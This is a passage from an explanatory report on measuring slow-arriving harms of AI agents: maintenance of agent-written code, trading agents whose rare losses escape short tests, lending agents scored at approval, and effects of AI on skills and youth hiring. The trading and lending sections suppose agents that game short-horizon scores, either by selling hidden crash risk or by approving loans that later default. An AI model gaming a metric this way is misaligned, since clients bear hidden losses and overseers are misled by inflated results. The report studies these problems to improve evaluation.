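Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, appear to contradict this. They followed 508 agent-created files and found that people made 83.2% of the 1,543 later commits to them. But they counted every kind of change over at least six months, and only 11.7% of the commits were bug fixes, while 21.8% added features. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026), a study of 33,596 agent contributions, found the same division of labour. When people referred back to an agent's contribution,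 59% of the references were to build on it, whereas 68% of agents' references to their own contributions were to correct them.

The 83.2% share attributed to people is probably too high as well. Sawada and colleagues credited a commit to an agent only if the committer's name matched a known agent account, so work that an agent did under a developer's name counted as human. People did most of the work on agents' files, but the study also found that those files received about half as many commits in the first month as comparable human files.

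Opening a fix is only part of a repair. Someone also has to notice the fault, trace it to its source, tell the agent what is wrong and check the result. If the agent writes the correction, the fix is recorded as the agent's, although a person may have spent most of the time on the repair. The 69.6% is therefore an estimate of who writes the fixes and a poor guide to who spends time on repairs.

It is an even poorer guide to who bears the cost, because a commit record contains an account name and a date but not hours or wages. The people behind the 27.4% could be salaried engineers repairing their employer's product or volunteers repairing a stranger's contribution. The cost of the engineers' work is missing only from the agent's score, while the volunteers' work may not be priced at all. Researchers could distinguish the two groups by matching accounts to employers and asking maintainers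 to log their time.

Studies that follow merged code also miss the work volunteers do on contributions they reject. The reviewers of curl, who had to read large numbers of unfounded bug reports, would not appear in any of these studies, because a report that leads to no change leaves no trace in the code.

### Projects before and after adoption

To measure whether a project as a whole slows down, which a commit-by-commit count can't show, researchers use difference-in-differences. Suppose warnings rise from 200 to 260 in projects that adopt an agent, and from 200 to 220 over the same months in similar projects that don't. Researchers attribute the difference between the two increases, 40 warnings, to the agent, assuming that both groups would have changed alike without it.

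*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used the same method to study agents that submit whole contributions. It separated projects with no earlier sign of an AI editor from those that already had one.

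| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent, no AI editor | Agent, after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | (+3%) | +36% | (+3%) |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | (−6%) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | (+19%) |
| Code complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Duplicated lines | (+7%) | (+8%) | (−1%) |

Figures in brackets are not statistically significant. Complexity rose in all three groups, by an average of about 39% in the two that adopted agents.

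The gains in speed did not always last. Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Projects that already had an AI editor gained little from an agent, and that gain soon faded. Over the six months that Agarwal and colleagues measured, output stayed higher only in projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool.

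The added complexity can explain part of the slowdown, but not most of it. In a second model by He and colleagues, more complex projects added fewer lines of code the following month. By the model's coefficient, a 42% rise in complexity would cut the lines added by about 22%, and it would take a rise of roughly 300% to cancel the whole gain from Cursor. He and colleagues think that many developers stopped using the tool, and projects that kept updating their Cursor settings did keep some of their speed.

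Much of the rise in warnings also came from the programs getting larger. After the second model adjusted for code growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%, which is a real deterioration but far smaller than 42%. The comparison for agents has a different weakness. In projects that already had an AI editor, complexity was significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent contribution, so something other than the agent was already raising it.

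A commercial source gives a much worse picture of duplication. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), the analytics firm GitClear examined 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 and found 81% more duplication than before AI tools spread. Changes to code more than a year old fell by 74%, and code that hides errors instead of dealing with them rose by 47%. GitClear has a commercial interest in these findings, since it offers in *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* to produce the same kinds of figures for any development team.

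Even if the figures are accurate, they may not measure the effect of AI. They compare one period with another without controlling for other changes in the industry, and AI tools contributed to only about a quarter of the commits. The two studies with control groups found no clear rise in duplication. GitClear's own results are also more mixed than the headline suggests. Its *AI Research Background* lists a January 2026 finding that heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users, but also 9 times as much churn (code that someone soon rewrites). The firm adds that this partly reflects who uses AI most.

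### If repair becomes cheap

Some developers reply that none of this matters much because the agents that create the debt can also remove it. Some evidence supports this, since agents already write most of the fixes to their own merges and remove code smells about as fast as they add them. If an agent can do the 12-hour repair of patch A in a little over an hour, waiting 120 days may look harmless.

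But the agent that makes repair cheap also makes care cheap. Let b be the extra work that the careful patch B takes, r the work of repairing patch A, and d the harm done before the repair plus the human time spent finding and checking it, all in hours. Patch A is the better choice only if its chance q of needing repair satisfies

q < b / (r + d)

With b at 3, r at 12 and d at 0, the limit is one in four. If agents cut both b and r to a tenth, the limit stays the same, at 0.3/1.2. Now suppose d is 2 hours and agents don't reduce it. The limit falls from 3/14, or 21%, before agents to 0.3/3.2, or 9%, with them. Faster coding then strengthens the case for the careful patch, because the harm and the checking now make up most of r + d.

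The reply succeeds only if d is small or also falls. That is plausible for an unused variable that no customer notices, but not for a security hole that someone exploits before it is fixed, because rewriting the code afterwards doesn't recover the loss.

A bolder version of the reply is that projects need not repair old code at all, since an agent can regenerate the whole program without its technical debt. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, an essay by a developer who reviews code for a fifteen-year-old project of over a million lines, argues against this. Users come to depend on everything a program observably does, including its speed and the order in which it lists results, even if no one promised it. The new code also lacks the review, testing and real use that the old code has been through. A rewrite can discard weeks of corrections that people gave the agent while building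 the first version.

The essay relies on experience and reasoning rather than measurements, and its argument is strongest for old programs with many users. A small internal tool with few users and a thorough test suite is a good candidate for regeneration, because the tests can confirm most of what matters. Where the tests are thin, the agent has no reliable statement of what to preserve. Adding a second agent to review the first doesn't fix this, according to the essay, because somebody still has to specify exactly what the program should do. A similar problem appeared in paired tests of inherited code, where much of the trouble came from behaviour that the existing tests had missed.

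Rewriting also helps volunteer projects less than it helps firms. A deployer can pay for the agent and assign its own engineers to check the result. A volunteer project that accepts a rewrite from outside has thousands of new lines to review, and its maintainers may no longer know the code they are responsible for. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues raise a similar concern about agents that fix their own work. In human teams, experienced colleagues usually take over abandoned code, but if an agent wrote the code and made every repair, the project may have no experienced colleague to take over when the agent's model is withdrawn.

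Frequent rewriting would also make the debt harder to measure. Liu and colleagues' method counts every issue in a file as resolved when the file is replaced, even though any hidden faults in the new version have had no time to appear. Rahman and colleagues' method counts every line in the old file as removed at once. A project that regenerated its code every few months would therefore look unusually clean in the first study and unusually unstable in the second, and neither result would show whether its users were better off.

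## Testing for financial losses that arrive late

When an agent's merged code needs a quick fix, it often gets one within a week. The flaw in a bad trading strategy can take far longer to show. The strategy may make money every month for ten years because the loss that would wipe out the gains is rare and hasn't happened yet.

### A rare loss in a short test

Suppose an agent's strategy earns 1 unit of money a month with probability 0.99 and loses 150 with probability 0.01. Selling insurance against a market crash works roughly like this, with a small premium every month and a huge payout once in a long while. The expected monthly result is

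0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.51

so the strategy loses about 6 a year on average. Yet the chance of getting through twelve months without the loss is 0.99¹², so about 89% of one-year tests show a gain of 12 and no loss. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss, the test has to run for 299 months, or about 25 years.

A sound strategy that earned 0.5 every month would make 6 in a year. A tester who ran it alongside the losing strategy for a year and kept the one with the higher score would choose the losing strategy 89% of the time. Risk measures based on how much returns vary wouldn't help, because the losing strategy's returns don't vary until the loss arrives.

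Testing 25 agents with unrelated risks for a year is about as informative as testing one for 25 years. But if all 25 sell insurance against the same crash, they all lose in the same month or none of them does, so the tester learns little more than from testing one.

### How an unskilled manager imitates a skilled one

Investors have the same difficulty with human fund managers, and they have tried to solve it through pay. Foster and Young (2007) proved in *The Hedge Fund Game* that pay based only on a fund's returns can't separate skilled managers from unskilled ones.

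In their example, a manager called Oz has no skill. He raises $100 million and sells 111 options, each of which pays its buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% chance happens within the year. Buyers pay the fair price of $100,000 per option, and Oz puts the total of $111 million into Treasury bills that yield 4%. There is a 90% chance that the event doesn't happen and the fund ends the year with $115.5 million. If it does happen, Oz pays out $111 million, which leaves his investors about $4.5 million.

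On average, the fund earns roughly what Treasury bills pay. But Oz charges the customary 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above the 4% benchmark, so he can expect more than $19 million in fees over five years. The fund has a 59% chance of not crashing in that time, in which case nobody finds out how little it earns on average.

The trick works for any target. To beat a benchmark by a factor x over some period, a manager sells fully covered options that pay out with probability 1 − 1/x. The fund reaches its target with probability 1/x and otherwise loses everything. An unskilled manager can therefore imitate an excess return of α a year for T years with probability

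(1 + α)⁻ᵀ

The chance of successfully faking an excess return of 3% a year for ten years is 74%. For 10% a year, it is 39%, so smaller returns are easier to keep faking. Reporting returns daily instead of yearly doesn't change these odds, because each day's gain is correspondingly easier to fake.

Annual fees reward imitators like Oz, who keeps the fees from good years after the fund crashes. Paying only on the final result prevents this, but an imitator can still earn a large fee. If the benchmark doubles over ten years and the fee is 20% of the final excess, a manager who fakes an extra 3% a year on $100 million has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million. Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund does little to deter them. The options are fairly priced, so the gamble doesn't lower the average value of the manager's stake, and the manager may be able to offset the risk with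 trades elsewhere.

Penalties fail because any penalty that keeps out an imitator also keeps out a skilled manager. Suppose a manager has to put $10 million in escrow and forfeits it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who can beat the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years could have made an extra $3.4 million by investing that money, and so wants a fee of at least that much. An imitator collects the fee with probability 74.4% and loses the $10 million with probability 25.6%, and so expects to profit if the fee exceeds $10 million × 0.256/0.744, which is also $3.4 million.

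That argument assumes that imitators care only about the average result, so a penalty could still deter an imitator who dreads losing the $10 million. More importantly, it assumes that investors see only returns. The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), concludes that postponing or recovering bonuses won't stop the gaming unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies.

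A deployer that runs its own trading agent can record every order and check those as well as the returns. A client who receives only a monthly statement is in the same position as Oz's investors. An agent could learn to sell crash insurance without intending to deceive anyone, because training that rewards whatever has earned the most by the end of a short episode would favour it over a sound strategy with smaller gains.

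### Longer tests of trading agents

Early tests of language-model traders were short. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, list one system tested for six months on five stocks and another for three months on three. They built a testing framework, FINSABER, to see whether such results would last.

They first repeated a published test of FinMem, a trading agent that stores past events in a layered memory. FinMem's developers had reported a 61.8% gain from trading Tesla shares over six months, while the share price fell 20.5%. In the repeat, FinMem gained 19.9% with one model and 5.3% with another.

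The main test covered 2004 to 2024. In each period, a fixed method chose stocks from the companies that were then in the S&P 500 index, including those that later left the stock market. A test on today's famous companies would exclude most of the failures. Depending on the method, the agents traded 63 to 91 different stocks in total. The table compares FinMem and a second agent, FinAgent, with buying and holding the stocks. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above a safe rate divided by how much returns vary, so higher is better.

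| Strategy | Yearly return, random stocks | Sharpe ratio, random stocks | Sharpe ratio, rising years | Sharpe ratio, falling years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.97 |

The agents took too little risk when markets rose and too much when they fell. FinAgent earned more than buy and hold on stocks with strong recent gains (14.0% against 9.9% a year), but with a lower Sharpe ratio. The models' training data may have covered these years, which should have helped them, so the poor results are more convincing. The figures for falling years are weaker evidence because a year counts as falling only if the index lost at least 20%, which leaves out 2022 and makes the results depend heavily on 2008.

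These agents ran on models from the GPT-4o generation, so the results are dated. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six newer small and mid-size models on the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. In 91 runs, no agent had a statistically significant alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market and to common investment styles doesn't explain. The average alpha was −2.3% a year (95% interval −4.7% to 0.1%).

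The 2020 runs also show how much the results depend on the end date. On average, the agents held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on 19 February and 14% at its low on 23 March. A test that ended at the low might have rated them well for selling. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they had only 42% in stocks, and over the whole period most of the models earned less than the index.

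*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had nine frontier models develop strategies for Chinese shares using results from 2022 and 2023, then froze the strategies and tested them on 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat a portfolio that held every share in equal amounts.

One year is also too short to prove that an agent has skill, even if no rare loss occurs. In Wang's runs, the typical standard error of alpha was 7.2 percentage points a year. If that error shrinks with the square root of the test's length, detecting a real advantage of 3% a year would take about 23 years. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. Of the ten with usable dates and real market prices, eight had no continuous test as long as a year.

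With longer histories, the model may have memorized what happened. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for the period after its training data ended. Hiding company names and dates reduces this advantage but may not remove it. For a new model, only the few months since its training are certain to be absent from its training data.

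### Contests and fleets in live markets

Live trading avoids the memory problem because models cannot have seen future prices, but it is slow. In Alpha Arena, a contest that gave each model $10,000, four of the six models lost money, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. DeepSeek was more than $13,000 ahead at one point but finished $489 ahead, so its result depended heavily on the closing date. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that one of nine models made money in the DeepFund test, during which the S&P 500 fell 6.9%.

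The longest live record here comes from a company that runs trading agents for its users. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the company's systems, DX Terminal Pro and DXAP. The last column of the table shows the chance that a test of each length would include a loss that has a 1% chance of occurring each month.

| Live test | Length | Chance of including the rare loss |
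|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | 16 days | 0.5% |
| DX Terminal Pro | 21 days | 0.7% |
| DeepFund | 24 trading days | 1.1% |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 days | About 2% |
| DXAP | 69 days | 2.3% |

In DX Terminal Pro, users put their own cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and agents traded it for them. 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit, and each swap cost 2.3% in fees whether or not it made money. The users bore the losses, so an operator that counted only trades and fees would have considered the product busy and successful.

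DXAP agents trade with leverage, borrowing to take larger positions. Most trade in simulated accounts at live prices. At the median leverage of five times, a 20% price move against the agent would wipe out its stake, and the exchange liquidates (forcibly closes) the position before that point. Of 6,400 closed positions, 205 (3.2%) were liquidated, but these made up 74% of gross losses. A random sample of 20 positions would have had a 52% chance of containing no liquidations.

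The agents used the same median leverage in calm and volatile markets, and the liquidation rate rose from 0.7% in the calmest sixth of positions to 4.3% in the most volatile sixth. The real risk is probably higher, because the simulated accounts liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would.

### Loans that default after approval

Loan defaults are much more common than market crashes, but a lending agent's score can still leave them out if scoring ends when the loan is approved. Suppose 100 people apply for loans. Each repaid loan earns the lender $80, and each default costs it $600. A strict agent approves 60 applicants, of whom 2% will default. A lenient agent approves the same 60 and another 30, of whom 15% will default.

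| | Strict agent | Lenient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loans approved | 60 | 90 |
| Expected defaults | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Interest from repaid loans | $4,704 | $6,744 |
| Losses on defaults | −$720 | −$3,420 |
| **Expected profit** | **$3,984** | **$3,324** |

A score that counts approvals is 50% higher for the lenient agent, although its extra loans lose $660. The extra loans would be worth making only if fewer than 11.8% of them defaulted. If the lender sells the loans before they default, the buyer bears the losses, and neither the agent's score nor most of the lender's accounts will show them.

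Fast growth in lending can make the default rate look too low, even to a lender that counts late defaults. Suppose 5% of loans default, all of them a year after approval, and the agent makes 100 loans in January, 200 in July and 400 the following January. By then 5 loans out of 700 have defaulted, an apparent rate of 0.7%. The remedy, as with young faults in code, is to follow each batch separately and compare batches at the same age.

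Past records also don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A lender whose staff were strict has little data on the people a more lenient agent would approve. It could approve a small random sample of them and see who repays, which costs money but measures the risk directly.

### Checking positions before the loss

A stress test calculates what an agent's current positions would lose in a chosen event. For the strategy that earns 1 a month, it could reveal the loss of 150 on the first day, without a 25-year wait. But the tester has to think of the right event. In Foster and Young (2007), *Hedge Fund Wizards*, Oz could bet on anything from a stock market fall to a hurricane in Florida. A calculation on fixed positions also misses what the agent does during the crisis, such as selling near the bottom. Replaying a real crash tests the agent's behavior, but the model's training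 data may include how that crash ended.

Limits on exposure work even when nobody has foreseen the event, provided the software enforces them. Barton and colleagues found that asking agents to state how far the price was from liquidation didn't make them trade smaller. Agents that stated it were liquidated more often, in 5.8% of cases against 1.2%, probably because more aggressive agents were more likely to state it. Wang had more success with an explicit rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets, which cut GPT-5.6 Luna's share in stocks by 30.3 points and its largest fall from a peak by 9.4 points. Giving a model a fixed limit seems to help more than asking it to calculate its risk, but a limit that blocks the order works even if the model doesn't follow instructions.

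Limiting the size of a losing bet reduces the losses, but the bet still loses money on average. At a third of its original size, the rare-loss strategy earns 0.33 in a normal month and loses 50 in a bad one, for an average loss of 0.17 a month. A limit on each account also does little to limit the total across accounts. In DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour, so many small positions could add up to a large one.

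With a reserve, the tester subtracts the expected loss from the agent's score when the agent makes the trade. Here the expected loss is 0.01 × 150, or 1.5 a month, so a quiet month scores −0.5 instead of 1. The tester must keep the reserve after quiet months, because releasing it would bring back the false gain. When the lenient lending agent approves its extra loans, the same method would subtract $2,700 from the $2,040 they seem to earn, leaving an expected loss of $660.

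The weakness of this method is that it relies on an estimate of how likely the rare loss is. If the tester puts the monthly chance at 0.5% instead of 1%, the charge falls to 0.75 and a quiet month scores +0.25, so the losing strategy looks sound again. It is hard to tell from past returns which figure is right. The strategy has a 30% chance of going ten years without the loss if the true risk is 1% a month, and a 55% chance if it is 0.5%. Whoever earns money from the trades has a reason to prefer the lower figure, so someone else should set the estimate.

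## Measuring slow effects on people's skills, dependence and jobs

Unlike a bad loan, a lost skill may never show up in anyone's accounts, because nobody records what a worker could have done without the AI. To measure slow effects on people, researchers have to compare those who used the AI with those who didn't, over enough time for a difference to develop. Most research so far has studied chatbots and other AI tools rather than agents.

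### Why satisfaction scores miss the loss

Users rate a session on what they have noticed by the time it ends, and a lost skill is hard to notice while the AI is still helping. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024) gave high-school students AI help with maths practice and later tested them without it. Those who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI, but according to The Hechinger Report, the chatbot users did not think it had made them learn less.

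Professionals may be somewhat better at judging how much they have learned. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), software developers learned a new programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant reported learning less, and they scored lower on a quiz. But both groups reported high enjoyment, so a satisfaction score would not have shown the difference.

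*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that usage records mostly show people applying skills they already have, and provide little evidence of whether anyone is learning new ones. Researchers therefore rely on three other study designs.

| Design | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removal test | Unaided work after a period with AI, and unaided work by people who never had it or by the same people earlier | The test often comes too soon to show lasting effects |
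| Long randomised trial | Groups with different access to AI, assigned by chance and followed for months | People drop out, and the AI goes out of date |
| Staggered adoption | Places or firms that already use the AI, and similar ones that don't yet | Early adopters may differ in other ways |

### Taking the AI away

Bastani and colleagues ran their removal test with nearly a thousand students in the autumn of 2023. They randomly assigned whole classrooms to practise with a chatbot like ChatGPT, with an AI tutor instructed to protect learning, or without AI. Both AI tools used GPT-4. Students had four 90-minute practice sessions, each on a different topic.

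Compared with practice without AI, the chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. On later tests without AI, the chatbot group's grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had it, while the tutor's safeguards prevented most of this harm. Both tools would have looked successful if measurement had stopped at the end of practice. The size of the practice gain also did not predict the later loss, since the tutor produced the larger gain and did less harm.

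In Shen and Tamkin's trial, 52 developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half of them could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports average quiz scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. Shen and Tamkin's paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The assistant saved about two minutes, which was not statistically significant.

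The trial was small, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The reported effect size implies a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points for the loss. Participants also took the quiz right after the tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that their scores may not predict longer-term skill.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four developers who had it write all their code averaged 39%, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65% and took less than three minutes longer. These groups are tiny. The developers also chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better learners.

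*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same difficulty. In this experiment, people solved logic puzzles without help, then with simulated AI help on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase, but they may have asked because they were already struggling. People also asked for help more often when they gave up less to get it. If that holds at work, people may practise less with an agent that needs only a one-line instruction than with a chatbot.

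A removal test also fails if participants quietly keep using AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings lowered this only to about 25%. The researchers switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. An employer testing its own staff would need similar checks.

### Losing a skill that people already had

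The students and developers were learning something new, so their results don't show whether experts lose skills they already have, a loss researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. The AI in these studies marks possible growths on the screen, and is neither an agent nor a chatbot.

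Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI, the doctors used it on some days but not others. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

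The centres had not withdrawn the AI, although reports often describe the result as what happens when doctors lose it. The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the season, a longer trend or a change in patients could explain the fall, though the fall remained after an adjustment for patients' age and sex.

A heavier workload is another possible explanation. The study included 795 colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and 1,382 from afterwards, counting those done with and without AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The number of advanced adenomas found, which are more likely to become cancer, barely changed.

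*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which doctors used AI and then worked without it. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
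|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may be temporary, occurring while doctors alternate between working with and without AI and fading once they stop using it. That is plausible, but the trial can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the statistical interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had many more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some deskilling.

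The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. A removal test should therefore record how much people used the AI, because finding no loss of skill might mean only that they ignored it.

### Following people for weeks or years

Emotional dependence on a chatbot may develop too slowly for a quiz or a practice session to detect. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial by OpenAI and MIT, followed 981 people for four weeks. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured outcomes such as loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use.

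Random assignment matters here because lonely people may turn to chatbots for company. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Half its users score 4 out of 5 for loneliness and use it for 40 minutes a day, while the others score 2 and use it for 10 minutes. Heavy users would still be 2 points lonelier than light users. If researchers had given the chatbot to a random half of these people, both halves would average about 3. A trial that randomises the type of chatbot but lets people choose how much to use it can show the effect of the type, but not of the amount.

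A four-week trial can show early changes in habits, but probably not whether someone's friendships weaken over a year. More people drop out of longer trials, and if those who leave are doing worst, the trial will understate the harm. Averages can also hide rare cases that matter for legal claims over psychological harm. If a chatbot severely harmed one user in a thousand, a trial of 981 users would have a 37% chance of including nobody harmed this way.

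Existing records can cover much longer periods. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The study links one pattern in their practice records to AI use. This pattern was associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. Among newer users who reached one of these competitions, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with better results where AI was not allowed.

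One explanation is that strong programmers use AI to practise better while others use it to avoid practice. But the programmers chose how to use AI, and the competitions select people who have already learned well. Codeforces doesn't enforce a limit on AI in its contests, so its ratings may partly measure the AI. A supervised competition without AI is closer to a removal test.

### Young workers whom firms don't hire

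When a firm gives work to AI instead of hiring a junior employee, the person not hired loses out without using the AI, so testing its users would miss that loss. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such losses in US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far language models can take over an occupation's tasks.

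Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The gap is

1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

so young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. This doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring, and fewer young workers left or lost their jobs than before. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%.

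The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap by adjusting for differences between occupations, but they don't present the gap as an effect of AI.

| Adjusted for | Difference in growth (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
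| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with college education | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education halves the difference, and with all three adjustments the result is consistent with no effect. Something else may have hurt young graduates, or adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. The exposed occupations had already diverged from others during the pandemic, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data.

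Other findings are more consistent with an effect of AI. The gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates peaked. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the US and the UK. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

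A closer test would compare firms that adopt AI with similar firms that haven't yet, as He and colleagues did for software projects that adopted the Cursor editor. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that firms choose when to adopt, that records of adoption are poor, and that firms may change their hiring before they adopt AI.

Adoption can also affect the firms in the comparison group. Suppose an adopter cuts its junior hiring from 10 people to 8 and wins customers from its rival, which then cuts from 10 to 9. Comparing the two firms shows a loss of one job, although together they have cut three.

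If firms don't hire juniors, there may be a shortage of experienced workers years later. A firm that trains nobody can still try to hire people trained elsewhere, so it bears only part of the harm from that shortage. The young people it turned away are harmed from the start.

### Predicting a late outcome from early measures

Waiting years for each result is impractical when developers replace their models every few months. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate a long-term effect from short-term measures. Researchers use older records containing both the early measures and the long-term outcome to learn how the measures predict the outcome. They then predict the long-term outcome for each person in a new experiment from that person's early measures. This prediction is the surrogate index, and the difference between the groups' average index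 values is the estimated long-term effect.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in Riverside, California. Using employment, earnings and benefit records from only the first six quarters, they estimated an effect close to the one measured over nine years.

The method's key assumption, surrogacy, is that the treatment changes the long-term outcome only through the early measures. Two people with the same early results should have the same expected outcome later, whether or not they received the treatment. The method also needs what Athey and colleagues call comparability, which means that the link between early and late results is the same in the older records as in the new experiment.

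Suppose an employer wants to know how a coding agent will affect junior engineers' unaided debugging score after two years. In its records from before agents, engineers who completed more tasks per week at three months scored higher later:

Predicted score = 30 + 5 × tasks

The employer then gives the agent to a random half of its new engineers. At three months, the engineers with the agent complete 9 tasks a week and the others complete 6. The index predicts scores of 75 and 60, a gain of 15 points. But the agent did much of the work, so the engineers who had it got less practice, and after two years they score only 50.

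Surrogacy has failed because completing 9 tasks with an agent doesn't build the same skill as completing 9 without one. The employer could improve the index by adding an unaided quiz at three months. Suppose the older records then give

Predicted score = 10 + tasks + 0.8 × quiz

| | Without agent | With agent | Effect of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per week at three months | 6 | 9 | +3 |
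| Unaided quiz at three months | 55 | 40 | −15 |
| Score predicted from tasks alone | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Score predicted from tasks and quiz | 60 | 51 | −9 |
| Actual score after two years | 60 | 50 | −10 |

The quiz corrects the estimate's sign and removes most of its error because it measures the skill that the agent displaces. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks may predict purchases for informative adverts, but a clickbait advert raises clicks without raising interest in the product, so it helps to also measure time spent on the website. Satisfaction at the end of a session has the same weakness as clicks if an AI can raise it without helping the user in the long run.

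The employer could not have discovered the failure from its three-month data, because neither the old records nor the new experiment contains both the treatment and the two-year score. Someone has to follow at least one group for the full two years, and a new agent that changes how people work could make the index unreliable again. Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a library of indices that have matched real long-term results. Such a library would also help developers who want to train agents on simulated outcomes.

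### What may carry over to agents

| Evidence | AI involved | When researchers measured the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Chatbot and tutor | After each topic |
| Shen and Tamkin | Chat assistant | The same session |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Image detector | Three months after its introduction |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Image detector | After its removal |
| OpenAI and MIT trial | Chatbot | Over four weeks |
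| Codeforces records | Unknown mix of tools | Over up to eight years |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Exposure to language models, not actual adoption | Over three and a half years |

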